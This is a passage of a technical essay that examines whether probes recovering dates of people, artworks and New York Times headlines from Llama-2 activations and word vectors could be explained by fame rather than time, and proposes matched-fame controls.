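This result is evidence that the probe has not just learned a separate signal for each century. It does not rule out fame as an explanation, because fame can change gradually. If people who died in the 1600s are on average more famous than those who died in the 1500s and less famous than those who died in the 1700s, a probe trained on the neighbouring centuries could use fame to place the held-out 1600s between them.

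Barenholtz left each of his five longer periods out of the probe's training in turn. For Llama-2-7B, the median error was between 97 and 133 years for the three middle periods, 337 years for the latest and 509 years for the earliest. The middle periods have training examples on both sides, so the probe can estimate their dates from anything that changes smoothly over time, including fame. For the first and last periods, it has to extend the trend beyond its examples. Neither fame nor the use of words typical of an era can be expected to keep changing at the same rate outside the training range, so the larger errors there are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

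A matched set would make the test more useful. If fame were equal across the periods, a probe could not use fame to place the missing period correctly.

### 194 household names

The March 2026 version of Barenholtz's paper used a much smaller list of 194 people, from Homer to Stephen Hawking. He looked up each person under a last name or a distinctive single name and trained probes on static vectors. The R² for year of birth was 0.48 with GloVe and 0.52 with Word2Vec, and the scores for year of death were similar.

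Most of these people are household names, so the list excludes the obscure figures who make up much of Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset. The probes still distinguished ancient people from modern ones, which suggests that dating does not require a contrast between obscure and famous people.

The list restricts fame only crudely, however. Barenholtz chose the people for their recognisable names, without trying to control for fame or make it equal across eras. Page views can easily differ a hundredfold among household names. Someone choosing by hand might include only the greatest figures from antiquity but some lesser ones from recent centuries, which would again link fame to date.

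GloVe's R² for year of death was similar on the two lists, at 0.46 on the short list of 194 people and 0.50 on the large list, but its errors were larger on the short list. The mean absolute error there was 364 years, so the root-mean-square error was at least that large. On the large list, where years of death have a standard deviation of roughly 450 years, an R² of 0.50 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 320 years. The short list has nearly the same R² despite larger errors because its dates are more spread out.

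The small training set, about 155 people, also affects the comparison and should lower the probe's score. Distinctive single names should raise it, because their vectors don't mix in common first names. With only about 39 test people, R² is also imprecise, and a true value of 0.3 or 0.7 would not be surprising.

Barenholtz's check of individual words is better evidence that the vectors contain more than fame. He found that similarity to "ancient", "greek" and "mythology" went with early birth years, and similarity to "industrial" and "revolution" with later ones. He then subtracted each person's cosine with "ancient" from their cosine with "modern". The difference correlated with birth year at 0.63 (an R² of 0.40), without a probe of 300 weights. As with the linguistic latitude of European capitals, the subtraction may cancel only part of any effect of fame, but the meanings of the two words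 are a simpler explanation for the correlation.

### Artworks and headlines

Gurnee and Tegmark also predicted the release dates of 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. R² was 0.788, 0.806 and 0.885 for the three sizes of Llama-2. They used the same page-view minimum as for world places, counted from 2018 to 2020, instead of a quota for each decade. The minimum is the same for every release year, but it selects different kinds of work from different periods. A song from 1955 qualifies only if people still looked it up more than sixty years later, while a film from 2019 could qualify through the publicity for its release.

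Matching works on the same page views would pair lasting classics with new releases, even though far more text may exist about the classics. Page views from the first few years after each work's release would be a fairer measure, but they are not available for most of the period. The probe could also infer a work's date from its creator, because the model's input included the creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It". Gurnee and Tegmark put all of a creator's works in either the training set or the test set, which prevents the probe from simply memorising a creator's dates, but it can still use what the model has learned about when that person was active.

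For 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020, R² was 0.564, 0.645 and 0.746. Salience is harder to separate from date here because the people and events in the news change from year to year. A headline about Barack Obama's administration probably comes from the first part of the decade, and one about Donald Trump's from the second. A president's name helps date a headline partly because the amount written about him varies by year, so equalizing that amount could remove the evidence the probe is supposed to detect.

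Gurnee and Tegmark used only headlines from five news desks and the first ten pages of the print edition. This excludes many minor stories but does not make the remaining ones equally prominent in every year. A closer match would use headlines from different years about the same person. For example, if a probe could order ten years of headlines about Vladimir Putin, his overall fame could not explain the result.
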